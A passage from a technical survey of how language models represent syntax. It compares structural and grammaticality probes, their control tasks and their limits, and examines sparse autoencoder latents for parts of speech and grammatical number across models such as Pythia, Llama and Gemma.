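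| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the embeddings, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, yet the real tags took far fewer bits to encode. This pattern held for both versions of the code. The code lengths were also stable across ten probe designs, which made it unnecessary to search for a selective probe.

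Little of the accuracy depends on context. A probe on the embeddings, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence, still tags 93.7% of words correctly, because most English words have one usual part of speech. Neither selectivity nor a short code shows that a network has computed a word's role in its sentence.

### When two controls disagree

As a control, Allen-Zhu and Li randomized the network's weights instead of the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that these two controls can rank probing methods in opposite orders.

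Instead of training a classifier on GPT-2's activations, they had GPT-2 predict the tag as its next token. They trained only a prefix, a set of 200 artificial token vectors placed before the input, to steer it towards the task. They compared this with conventional probes on part-of-speech tagging:

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
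|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting ranks best when the methods are compared on the random network, because it scores barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, but it ranks worst on the control task. Its selectivity there is 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe.

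The last column helps to explain the disagreement. All three methods did worse at memorizing random tags when the network was random. Because a trained network's activations make memorizing easier, control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe's capacity to memorize, and a low selectivity may reflect both.

This weakens control tasks as a way of ranking probes, but it doesn't show that prompting learns less by itself. The prefix affects every layer of the network, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in a random network may prevent the prefix from learning anything. Prompting's low score on random networks could mean that they are hard to steer.

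### Trees without meaning

Word meanings can help a tree probe too, which is why Zhao and colleagues used artificial text. In "The dog chased the ball", the words alone suggest which noun is the subject. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with invented ones that had the same grammatical form. "The keys to the cabinet rattle" might become "The drunts to the florb splock". The tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

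"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax? Experiments with Jabberwocky Probing" trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on nonsense sentences with normal grammar. Both probes calculate distances between words in the same way, but the perceptron probe is trained to get the final tree right rather than each distance. On the nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS (the percentage of tree edges it gets right, ignoring direction) fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that had only word vectors and positions.

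The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. One baseline ignored the words and always predicted the most common links for sentences of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by joining every word to the next, so a correlation of that size is not evidence of syntax.

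The result shows that accuracy on ordinary sentences overstates how well these probes isolate syntax, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes may be at fault, since they weren't trained on invented words. The models weren't either, so their activations may be less informative for invented words than for familiar ones. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also point out that the task is much simpler than real parsing. Five words can form only 125 trees if one ignores the direction and type of the links, but over a billion if one includes them.

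### Distance and depth

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined which links structural probes get right. They used activations from the 16th layer of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They tested the structural probe and the Polar Probe, which also predicts each link's direction and type. They trained both on the English Web Treebank, then tested them on its held-out sentences and on 80,000 sentences they generated from small grammars.

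Both probes did much better than a baseline that used the raw activations, but their accuracy fell sharply for links with more words between their two ends and for links deeper in the tree. When adverbs separated subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words reduced accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the deepest links in the treebank, the probes did no better than the baseline.

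Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is under the model, had little effect on the probes' success. This counts against the idea that the probes succeed only on predictable phrases, though this test differs from replacing words with nonsense.

In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are deepest in the tree but adjacent, while the outermost, "mouse" and "moves", are the least deep but farthest apart. The probes did better on the inner pairs, so closeness mattered more than depth.

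The probe made errors even on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big." It tended to link the verb to both nouns. A tree can't contain loops, so the probe then had to leave out the link between the nouns, and most of the resulting trees were wrong. BERT, which reads in both directions, did somewhat better.

These errors were more common when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The keys to the cabinets rattle". The model itself can predict the correct verb more easily in such sentences, because a second plural noun reinforces the correct form. The probe's errors are therefore a poor predictor of the model's, although the probe could still be reading some of the information that the model uses.

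Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias the probe towards short links. The network may also encode trees in a way that no linear probe can recover, or it may not encode them fully. Training the probe on more varied sentences would help distinguish the first explanation from the others.

### Which tree is correct

Linguists agree that "keys" is the subject of "rattle", but they disagree about some other links. Universal Dependencies prioritizes links between content words, so it attaches "cabinet" to "keys" and treats "to" as a marker on "cabinet". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more importance to function words, so it attaches "to" to "keys" and "cabinet" to "to". For "has chased", the root of the sentence is "chased" in Universal Dependencies and "has" in SUD.

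For "The keys to the cabinet rattle", Universal Dependencies (UD) and SUD differ in one link out of five. A probe that recovered the UD tree perfectly would score only 80% against SUD annotations because of this difference in convention. A probe that made a grammatical error, linking "rattle" to "cabinet" instead of "keys", would also score 80% if its other links matched SUD.

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained probes on Universal Dependencies (UD) and its surface-syntactic variant, SUD, in 13 languages, using a multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language. They combined a probe that predicts the distance between words in the parse tree with one that predicts each word's depth, so that they could also recover the direction of the links. With a weighted average of all BERT's layers, the probes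 were about 4 points more accurate on UD than on SUD. The gap exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese in BERT's best layers. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions to this preference for UD.

The preference for Universal Dependencies over SUD may come partly from the probe and not from BERT. Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes and found almost identical accuracy, 89.9% and 89.6%, which ruled out the explanation that SUD is simply harder to learn. But the strength of the preference was correlated with differences in the shape of the trees. SUD trees are taller, because function words add extra levels, and structural probes do worse on deep links. In Japanese, the average height is 8.18 in SUD and 4.40 in Universal Dependencies, while in Turkish it is 3.37 and 3.01.

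*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) argues that conclusions about a model's syntax can depend on the grammatical formalism. This problem is greatest for scores that count every link. Testing whether the probe finds the subject of a simple verb can avoid most of it.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

If structural probes measure syntax that a model uses, we might expect models with more accurate probes to make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5.

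They trained three kinds of tree probe on automatically parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the activations with an orthogonal transformation and then rescales each dimension, and the head-word probe, which predicts which word each word attaches to. They selected the probes by their accuracy on the treebank and applied them to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair. Separately, they measured how often each model gave that sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner.

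They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe accuracy + error

A slope β₁ of 0.133 means a model whose probe scores 10 points higher is expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation between models that the line explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

| Sentences | Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
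|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| All of BLiMP | Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| All of BLiMP | Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Structural | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Head-word | −0.205 | 1.0 | 0.041 |
| Anaphor agreement | Structural | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Anaphor agreement | Orthogonal | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.364 |

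The only significant results for the tree probes concerned anaphor agreement, as in "The cats licked themselves" rather than "itself". Agarwal and colleagues are wary of this exception because their control probe, whose task has nothing to do with sentence structure, significantly predicted how well models did on irregular word forms. The control probe's task was to predict how similar two words with the same part of speech were in an older set of word vectors that ignore context. With 13 grammatical phenomena and several probes, an isolated correlation isn't strong evidence.

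An overall UUAS might fail to predict behaviour because most links, such as those between articles and nouns, are irrelevant to the choice that BLiMP tests. The researchers therefore chose four difficult sets of sentence pairs and checked only the critical link, for example between subject and verb. For most models, in three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60% of cases. Two unrelated results that were each right half the time would match in 50%. The researchers also compared each model's UUAS on pairs it judged correctly with its UUAS on pairs it got wrong. At least five models had significantly higher UUAS on the correctly judged pairs in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets.

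These results make it hard to defend probe accuracy as a measure of a model's grammatical ability. They are weaker evidence about what information the models use. A correlation across 32 models could miss a modest effect, and a structural probe that confuses "keys" with "cabinet" may fail to find a link that the model represents. Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the model doesn't use the tree it represents or the probe recovers that tree incorrectly.

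### Probes for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 avoid having to choose a syntax tree by testing whether activations distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Using the model's own probabilities instead would mix grammaticality with length, meaning and word frequency. For example, the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is probably more likely than a long, unusual sentence with perfect grammar.

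In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made their own training data from 50,000 sentences of newspapers and books. They damaged a copy of each sentence by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token to distinguish originals from damaged copies. They tested the probe on benchmarks like BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler.

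They scored the probe in two ways. One was the share of minimal pairs in which the grammatical sentence got the higher score. The other compared any grammatical sentence with any ungrammatical one, which is harder because the two may have nothing else in common. In both cases, 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on four BLiMP phenomena, with probabilities averaged per token:

| Phenomenon | Minimal pairs, probability | Minimal pairs, probe | Any two sentences, probability | Any two sentences, probe |
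|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Ellipsis (omitting repeated words) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The probe's advantage was largest when the sentences were unrelated. Its training data contained no agreement errors, except perhaps by accident, so it can't have learned agreement from its labels. As expected of a probe for grammar, it did worse than sentence probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

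Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters using an even simpler probe, the mass-mean probe, which can learn very little by itself. It averages the activations for grammatical sentences (μ₁) and for ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and its only direction is the difference, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. After centring the activations, it classifies a sentence as grammatical if its activation x satisfies θ · x > 0.

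They fitted this probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. A probe counted as successful if it scored significantly higher than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 points. The success rate across BLiMP's 67 sets ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model to 94.0% for the largest. A probe could meet this standard without being highly accurate. Average accuracy on English was 66.6% in the five models with the clearest signal.

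Li and Kim then tested whether the probe was detecting something else:

- For probability, they fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it had been tracking probability, it should have failed on new sentences, but the largest average drop in any model was 3.2 points.
- For plausibility, they tested it on sentences that were all implausible, where only half were ungrammatical. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on average.
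- For other properties, such as truth and vividness, they removed from θ the part that it shared with directions for those properties. The probe worked about as well as before. When they instead removed the average direction of other grammaticality probes, it stopped working.

A probe fitted to one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others, which suggests that the models represent something more general than particular errors. Probes also transferred between languages. With Gemma-2-9B, Wang and colleagues' English-trained probe scored 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability. Li and Kim found that transfer was nearly complete in the Llama models but much weaker in Qwen3-4B and one version of OLMo.

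Together, these controls are much stronger than those for tree probes, but the probes could still be detecting very unexpected words instead of grammaticality. Both studies compared the probe with the probability of the whole string, in which one such word can be lost among many ordinary ones. If the network kept a record of that word, the record would be a useful signal of ungrammaticality. The test on implausible sentences is some evidence against this explanation, because those sentences contain unexpected words whether or not they are grammatical.

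### Searching for a violation detector

Neither grammaticality probe shows that the model uses the distinction. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for latents that detect errors and make ungrammatical sentences less probable. They used existing sparse autoencoders for six models, from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 13 phenomena, they selected the latents whose activity increased most on the ungrammatical sentences, then set those latents to zero.

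They set three conditions for a genuine detector. Removing the latents should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing random latents does, leave the probability of grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and make ungrammatical sentences more probable relative to grammatical ones. Most phenomena met the first condition in at least one layer. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, met all three with statistical significance in the same layer.

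In a typical failure, the latents selected for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 affected the output, but the effect was barely specific to errors. Removing 15 of them raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and that of grammatical ones by 0.229, while removing random latents lowered both by about 0.02.

The third condition is stricter than its description suggests. Hardy and Padó calculated it from the two sentences' log-probabilities after the removal, not from how much each had changed, so a phenomenon could pass only if the altered model gave the ungrammatical sentences higher log-probabilities on average. For determiner-noun agreement, removing the latents raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.046. This looks fairly selective, but determiner-noun agreement failed the condition because the model still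 gave the grammatical sentences higher log-probabilities on average.

A left-to-right model calculates the probability of "itself" in "The cats licked itself" at the word "licked", before it reaches the error. Up to that point, its activations are identical for both sentences in the pair. A latent that responds to the error can only lower the probability of what comes after it, which here is a full stop. The selection method therefore finds latents that respond after the mistake, and could easily miss those that made the wrong word improbable, such as a latent that marks "cats" as plural.

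Li and Kim could read grammaticality from the activation at the word where the error became clear, but not from the activation at the word before. This limits what the probes can tell us, because a model's activations can encode an error without that information having helped the model predict the correct word.

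## Sparse autoencoder latents compared with parts of speech and grammatical number

Researchers have compared sparse autoencoder latents from pretrained language models with parts of speech and grammatical number. They found groups of latents that match a part of speech, and latents for plural nouns that influence the model's choice of verb. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder.

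### Seventeen parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli and colleagues used GUM, an English treebank of academic, legal, news and other texts. It has 14,353 sentences and about 252,000 tokens, each labelled with one of the 17 Universal Dependencies part-of-speech tags. They ran the text through Llama-3-8B, took the activations at layer 30, near the end of the network, and encoded them with a publicly available autoencoder with 131,072 latents.

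For each tag, they trained a linear probe on the latents to separate words with that tag from all others. A penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. They ranked the latents by weight and asked how many they needed to account for the category. If T(c) is the set of tokens with tag c, the coverage of the top k latents is

Cov(c, k) = (number of tokens in T(c) on which at least one of the top k latents is active) / (number of tokens in T(c)).

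Suppose the top latent for nouns is active on 60 of 100 nouns, the next is active on 30 that the first missed, and a third is active on 6 more. Coverage rises from 60% to 90% to 96%. Bondielli and colleagues stopped adding latents once coverage reached 95%, so this group would have three.

The real groups had about 4 latents for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", 11 for determiners, 34 for nouns, 52 for verbs and 81 for adjectives. All the groups together contained 498 different latents, and 12% of these belonged to more than one group. A classifier given only these 498 latents predicted the right tag 87% of the time, nearly as often as one given every latent. With 498 random latents, accuracy fell to 24%. Random latents are a weak baseline because most latents in such a large set are rarely active and provide little information to a classifier.

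Bondielli and colleagues warn against reading the group sizes as a measure of how abstractly the model represents each category. English has few determiners, so a handful of latents that each respond to one word form would cover them without representing determiners as a class.

### How exclusive the groups are

High coverage doesn't make a group specific to its category, since a latent that was active on every word would cover all the nouns by itself. Bondielli and colleagues therefore checked which groups were active on each kind of word in held-out sentences. Let M(c, c′) be the share of tokens with tag c on which at least one latent from the group for c′ is active. The distinctiveness of c is

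D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′), summed over all 17 tags c′.

The denominator is the average number of groups active on a word of category c. For nouns, D is 0.34 and M(c, c) is 0.95, so an average of about 2.8 groups are active on a noun, including the noun group. For interjections, the average is about 10. The mean distinctiveness is 0.27. A score of 1 would mean that only the right group was active, and 0.06 would mean that all 17 groups were equally active.

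The researchers also built simple sentences such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". This time they counted a group as predicting its tag whenever any of its latents was active, without training a classifier. Recall was 0.94, so the right group nearly always had an active latent, but precision was only 0.19, meaning about four in five predictions were wrong.

Some of these errors came from latents that respond to the first word of a sentence, whatever it is. When the researchers put "1." before a sentence starting with "I", the latents that had been active on "I" became active on the number instead. Other overlaps arose because some words can be more than one part of speech. Verb latents were active on some nouns, as one might expect with words like "drink". The groups for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions also overlapped, because words like "after" and "since" can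 be either.

The classifier shows that latents can carry enough information to identify a part of speech even when their groups overlap this much. It could use how strongly each latent activates and weigh the latents against each other. A researcher who labels a latent "noun" and treats any activation as a sign of a noun ignores both its strength and the other latents, and would often be wrong.

### The tie with context-free embeddings

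The comparison with simpler inputs matters most for what these results say about syntax:

| What the probe received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw activations from layer 30 | 0.92 |
| Autoencoder latents from layer 30 | 0.88 |
| Token embeddings, before any processing of context | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder latents, with a random tag assigned to each word | 0.54 |

Accuracy is the safer measure here because Bondielli and colleagues give the latent probe's macro F1, which weights all tags equally, as 0.97 in their text but 0.78 in their table. The gap they report between real and random tags fits the lower value.

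They conclude from the result with random tags that the identity of the word plays only a minor role. But real tags are easier to learn from the words alone than random ones are, because nouns, for instance, tend to have similar embeddings. The embedding probe did as well as the latents without access to the rest of the sentence.

The tie doesn't prove that the latents contain no information about context. An embedding probe must give "drink" the same tag in "to drink" and "the drink", whereas a probe on the latents could tell them apart but make mistakes on other words. Scoring the probes only on words that occur with several tags would show whether this happens. The raw activations scored 4 points higher than the embeddings, which suggests that layer 30 holds some contextual information that the latents lose or make harder to read. So far, the accuracy of 0.88 is evidence that the latents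 separate kinds of words, but not that they reflect a word's role in its sentence.

The results from other layers are slightly more encouraging. Between layers 2 and 15, mean distinctiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.32, while the total number of latents in the groups fell only slightly, from 530 to 501. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the improvement may come from differences between the autoencoders rather than from the model.

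### Finding plural latents through their effects

Grammatical number allows a stronger test than part of speech because it directly affects the verb form. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for latents that affect the verb form in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. They trained autoencoders on the output of every attention layer and MLP. They also trained one on the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and one on the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

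Their sentence pairs differed only in the number of one noun, as in "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They searched in three steps:

1. They kept latents whose values on singular and plural sentences hardly overlapped.
2. They used gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change, to pick out latents likely to influence the verb.
3. They edited the remaining latents. On "dogs", they gave the latent the value it has on "dog", and the other way round, then measured how far the model's preference for singular verbs moved.

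To measure that preference, B, they compared the log-probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. A single pair such as "is" and "are" would have been misleading, because an edit might change how much the model favours "is walking" over "walks", for instance. They gave more weight to likely verbs and penalized edits that disturbed the model's other predictions. The effect of removing the plural value is

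strength = [B(edited plural sentence) − B(plural sentence)] / [B(singular sentence) − B(plural sentence)].

A strength of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated the plural sentence like the singular one. The formula for adding the plural value to a singular sentence is the mirror image. These are the results for the strongest embedding latent in each model, including two larger models that Solinsky and Pakhomov tested later:

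| Model | Beginning of the sentence | Plural value removed | Plural value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | The man/men in the park | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | The man/men that the dog bites | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | The man that the dog/dogs | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | The man/men in the park | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | The man/men that the dog bites | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | The man that the dog/dogs | 1.10 | 0.37 |
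| Llama-3.1-8B | The man/men in the park | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The man/men that the dog bites | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The man that the dog/dogs | 0.88 | 0.96 |

These are large effects for one latent out of thousands. Solinsky and Pakhomov also traced the information further into Pythia. One latent in the first MLP marks plural nouns, and another in the last attention layer promotes plural verbs. When they changed the noun latent on "dogs" to the value it has for a singular noun, the verb latent moved 75% of the way to its own value for a singular noun.

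Many of the Pythia-70M latents that correlated with plural nouns did not influence the verb, so a label like "plural noun" can be accurate for a latent that plays no part in agreement.

The effect of editing a latent can also be misleading. Raising one latent in the fifth MLP at the end of "The dog that the woman sees" reliably made plural verbs more likely. But in unedited runs, the latent's value depended on the number of "woman", not of the subject, "dog". The model therefore doesn't use it to make the main verb agree with the subject. After this, Solinsky and Pakhomov also required a latent to take clearly different values in the right contexts without any editing.

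### Plural latents for people, objects and other languages

Pythia's plural latents also differ in meaning. One responds most strongly to people ("children", "villagers", "engineers"), another to objects ("lamps", "brushes", "transistors") and a third to words connected with art, learning and religion ("poems", "scholars", "saints"). The larger models had fewer latents that affected the verb, and each had one latent that dominated across all three sentence types.

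Some number latents apply to more than one language. The main plural-verb latent in Pythia's unembedding matrix also favours French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno". Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied this systematically with treebanks in 23 languages. For each language and property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on the middle layer of a model and found the 32 latents that most influenced the probe. Up to half of these latents were the same across languages.

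When Brinkmann and colleagues removed the latents shared by at least two languages in Llama-3-8B, the probes' performance fell to 61% on average, close to chance. This shows that the probes depend on shared latents, but the drop doesn't show that the model does, because they had chosen those latents for their influence on the probes. Their translation results are better evidence that the model depends on the latents, since editing them changed the grammar of its output.

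### Marked plurals and unmarked singulars

In linguistics, the marked member of a pair carries an explicit sign of its category. "Keys" is marked for plural by its -s, while "key" has no ending for singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that Pythia represents number in a similar way, with a marker for plural and nothing for singular. Almost every noun latent that affected the verb had high values on plurals and low values on singulars. Singular noun latents appeared only in a set of longer, 11-token sentences.

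The results for verbs fit this account, although the paper describes them inconsistently. According to the abstract, latents for singular verbs were less effective than those for plural verbs. In the detailed results, however, the most important mechanism in every set of sentences was the suppression of a singular-verb latent. This latent favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject reduces its activation.

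The researchers checked whether the pattern held in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their gradient search had missed important latents, so they tested every latent in the embedding autoencoders (16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama). All the latents with a substantial effect were plural latents, except one in Llama.

The direction of a second asymmetry differed between models. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural value changed the verb more than adding it did, but in Llama, adding it had the larger effect for the dominant latent in all three types of sentence.

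### Whether the asymmetry belongs to the model

The latents of most autoencoders can't be negative, which makes it difficult to represent both sides of a contrast. *AbsTopK* (2025) explains that such an autoencoder must either split the contrast between two latents or lose one side. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also describes this splitting and proposes a latent that can represent both sides. The autoencoder's design could therefore explain the missing singular latents.

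A small example shows how. Suppose all nouns share a vector n, and the model treats number symmetrically, adding d for plural and subtracting d for singular. An autoencoder can reproduce this perfectly with two latents:

- One has the direction n − d and is active on every noun.
- The other has the direction 2d and is active only on plural nouns.

A singular noun is then n − d, and a plural noun is (n − d) + 2d = n + d. The latents look like a general noun marker and a plural marker, with no marker for singular, even though the model represents the two symmetrically. The autoencoder could equally well have marked the singular, but marking the rarer value is sparser. In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, 68% of subjects were singular, so a singular latent would be active about twice as often as a plural one. Allowing negative values might not restore the symmetry,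 since a noun latent plus a plural latent would still need the fewest active latents.

The interventions are better evidence about the model. Removing and adding the plural value should change the activation by the same amount in opposite directions, so if one edit has a larger effect, the cause must lie in the rest of the network. For "The men that the dog bites", removing any one of eight plural latents in Pythia closed between 20% and 64% of the gap, while adding one closed between 3% and 21%. Pythia seems to require several signs of a plural before it gives a plural verb the higher probability, as one would expect if singular were the default. Llama's results don't have this pattern, so the only evidence for an unmarked singular in Llama is the missing latents, which could be an artifact of the autoencoder.

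Research without autoencoders also offers some support. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) measured how much each word contributed to a recurrent network's choice of verb. Plural nouns contributed most to the choice of a plural verb, while words that have no number also contributed strongly to the choice of a singular verb. Linzen and colleagues' network made slightly more errors when the distractor was plural. People do too, but the difference is much larger.

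*Language acquisition* (2023), by contrast, found that language models favoured plural verbs early in training, and that this preference never went away on the harder tests. The two findings may be compatible. An English plural verb usually has the same form as the infinitive, so a model could favour that form in general and still treat singular nouns as unmarked. Solinsky and Pakhomov's strengths can't reveal such a general preference, because a constant added to B cancels out of the formula. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) has a measure that can, which divides the probability of the correct verb by that of the incorrect one, separately for singular and plural subjects.

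One could also test the asymmetry without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average activation of singular nouns from that of plural nouns and measuring where words without number, such as adverbs, fall along the resulting direction. If they fall near the singular nouns, the model represents singular as the absence of a plural marker, and if they fall midway, it represents both values.

### Words paired with syntactic positions

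Another way to judge latents is to decide beforehand which ones there should be. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Each word in a given position, such as "actor" as subject, counts as one concept, which gives 159 concepts (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs). The researchers trained ordinary top-k autoencoders on sentence representations from six models, as well as supervised ones with the 159 concepts as extra training targets.

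They also constructed a third kind from a theory of how networks combine words with positions. In a tensor product representation, every word has a vector f and every position a vector r. Multiplying each entry of f by each entry of r gives a grid of numbers, written f ⊗ r, that stands for the pair. The theory approximates the activation h for a sentence as

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b,

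where the matrix W and the vector b are learned. From this formula, the researchers calculated an encoder with one latent per concept.

The quality score of a latent is the probability that it is higher on a random sentence containing its concept than on one without it, so chance is 50%. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Model | Top-k | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5 | 99.99 | 99.8 |
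| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6 | 97.3 | 99.98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

For ModernBERT, the top-k autoencoder reconstructed the activations slightly better than the supervised one (98.0% of the variance versus 96.8%) but matched the concepts much less closely.

The scores are not quite comparable, though. The top-k autoencoders had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents. Each latent was paired with the concept it matched best in the training data, and the score is the average over all latents. Latents that match no concept lower the score, even if others match all 159 concepts perfectly. The score could also be high if many latents matched the same few concepts and none matched the rest.

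The labels are also grammatically ambiguous because the subject is always the second word. A latent for "actor as subject" could just as well be a latent for "actor as the first noun". Passive sentences such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would distinguish the two.

The constructed autoencoders also raise the question of whether each latent should represent a noun paired with a grammatical role. The researchers refitted the formula for the three embedding models, leaving out all sentences with certain nouns as subject or certain others as object. It still explained 95% of the variance on sentences with the omitted pairings, compared with 97% on familiar ones. This suggests that a noun such as "actor" contributes something similar in both positions. A separate latent for each pairing would match its label perfectly but hide this similarity.

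### Why a category can spread over many latents

When a category corresponds to dozens of latents, the autoencoder may have broken up something the model represents simply. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes two ways this happens. In splitting, several latents share one concept. In absorption, a specialized latent takes over part of a broader one, so a latent for "children" might also encode that the word is plural while the general plural latent stays off. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect splitting in Pythia, where two of the plural-noun latents in the first MLP had almost identical effects on everything downstream.

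To check whether the autoencoder has split one plural feature into several latents, one can take the average difference between the model's activations on plural and singular nouns and use it to edit the activations directly. If this direction changes the verb as much as all the plural latents together, for both people and objects, one direction is enough to represent number in the model. One can also train autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. If the larger ones have more plural latents with the same effects, the extra latents come from the autoencoder.

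Another possibility is that the model itself uses many directions. Even in the small networks that Hindupur and colleagues trained, the activations for a single part of speech varied along several dimensions, so a group of latents can be an accurate description. In that case, no single direction should reproduce the whole effect, autoencoders trained from different random seeds should find similar groups, and latents within a group should have different effects. For example, the latent for plural people might affect the verb when added to "villager" but not when added to "lamp".

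The problem may instead be the category itself. Universal Dependencies uses the tag X for words that fit no other category, and in Bondielli and colleagues' study this tag needed about 82 latents, more than any other. There is no reason to expect a model to have a latent for such a mixed group. The interjections include "like", "well" and "God", which have little in common besides how people use them in conversation.

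A single word can also combine properties that linguists label separately. French "il" is both masculine and singular, and Brinkmann and colleagues found that masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their latents, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of properties. A latent for "masculine singular" would match neither label exactly but could describe French pronouns well. Latents may also follow classes broader than a single part of speech. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that are active on a large share of tokens and found that a general class of "meaningful words" predicted many of them well, while the class of verbs did not.

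*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) acknowledges this risk in its own method, which uses supervised latents as the standard for unsupervised ones and could overlook useful latents that don't fit the chosen categories. Researchers can make almost anything fit if they choose a category after looking at the latents, so a fair test of a different category would define it in advance and check whether it matches fewer latents, more exclusively, on new data.

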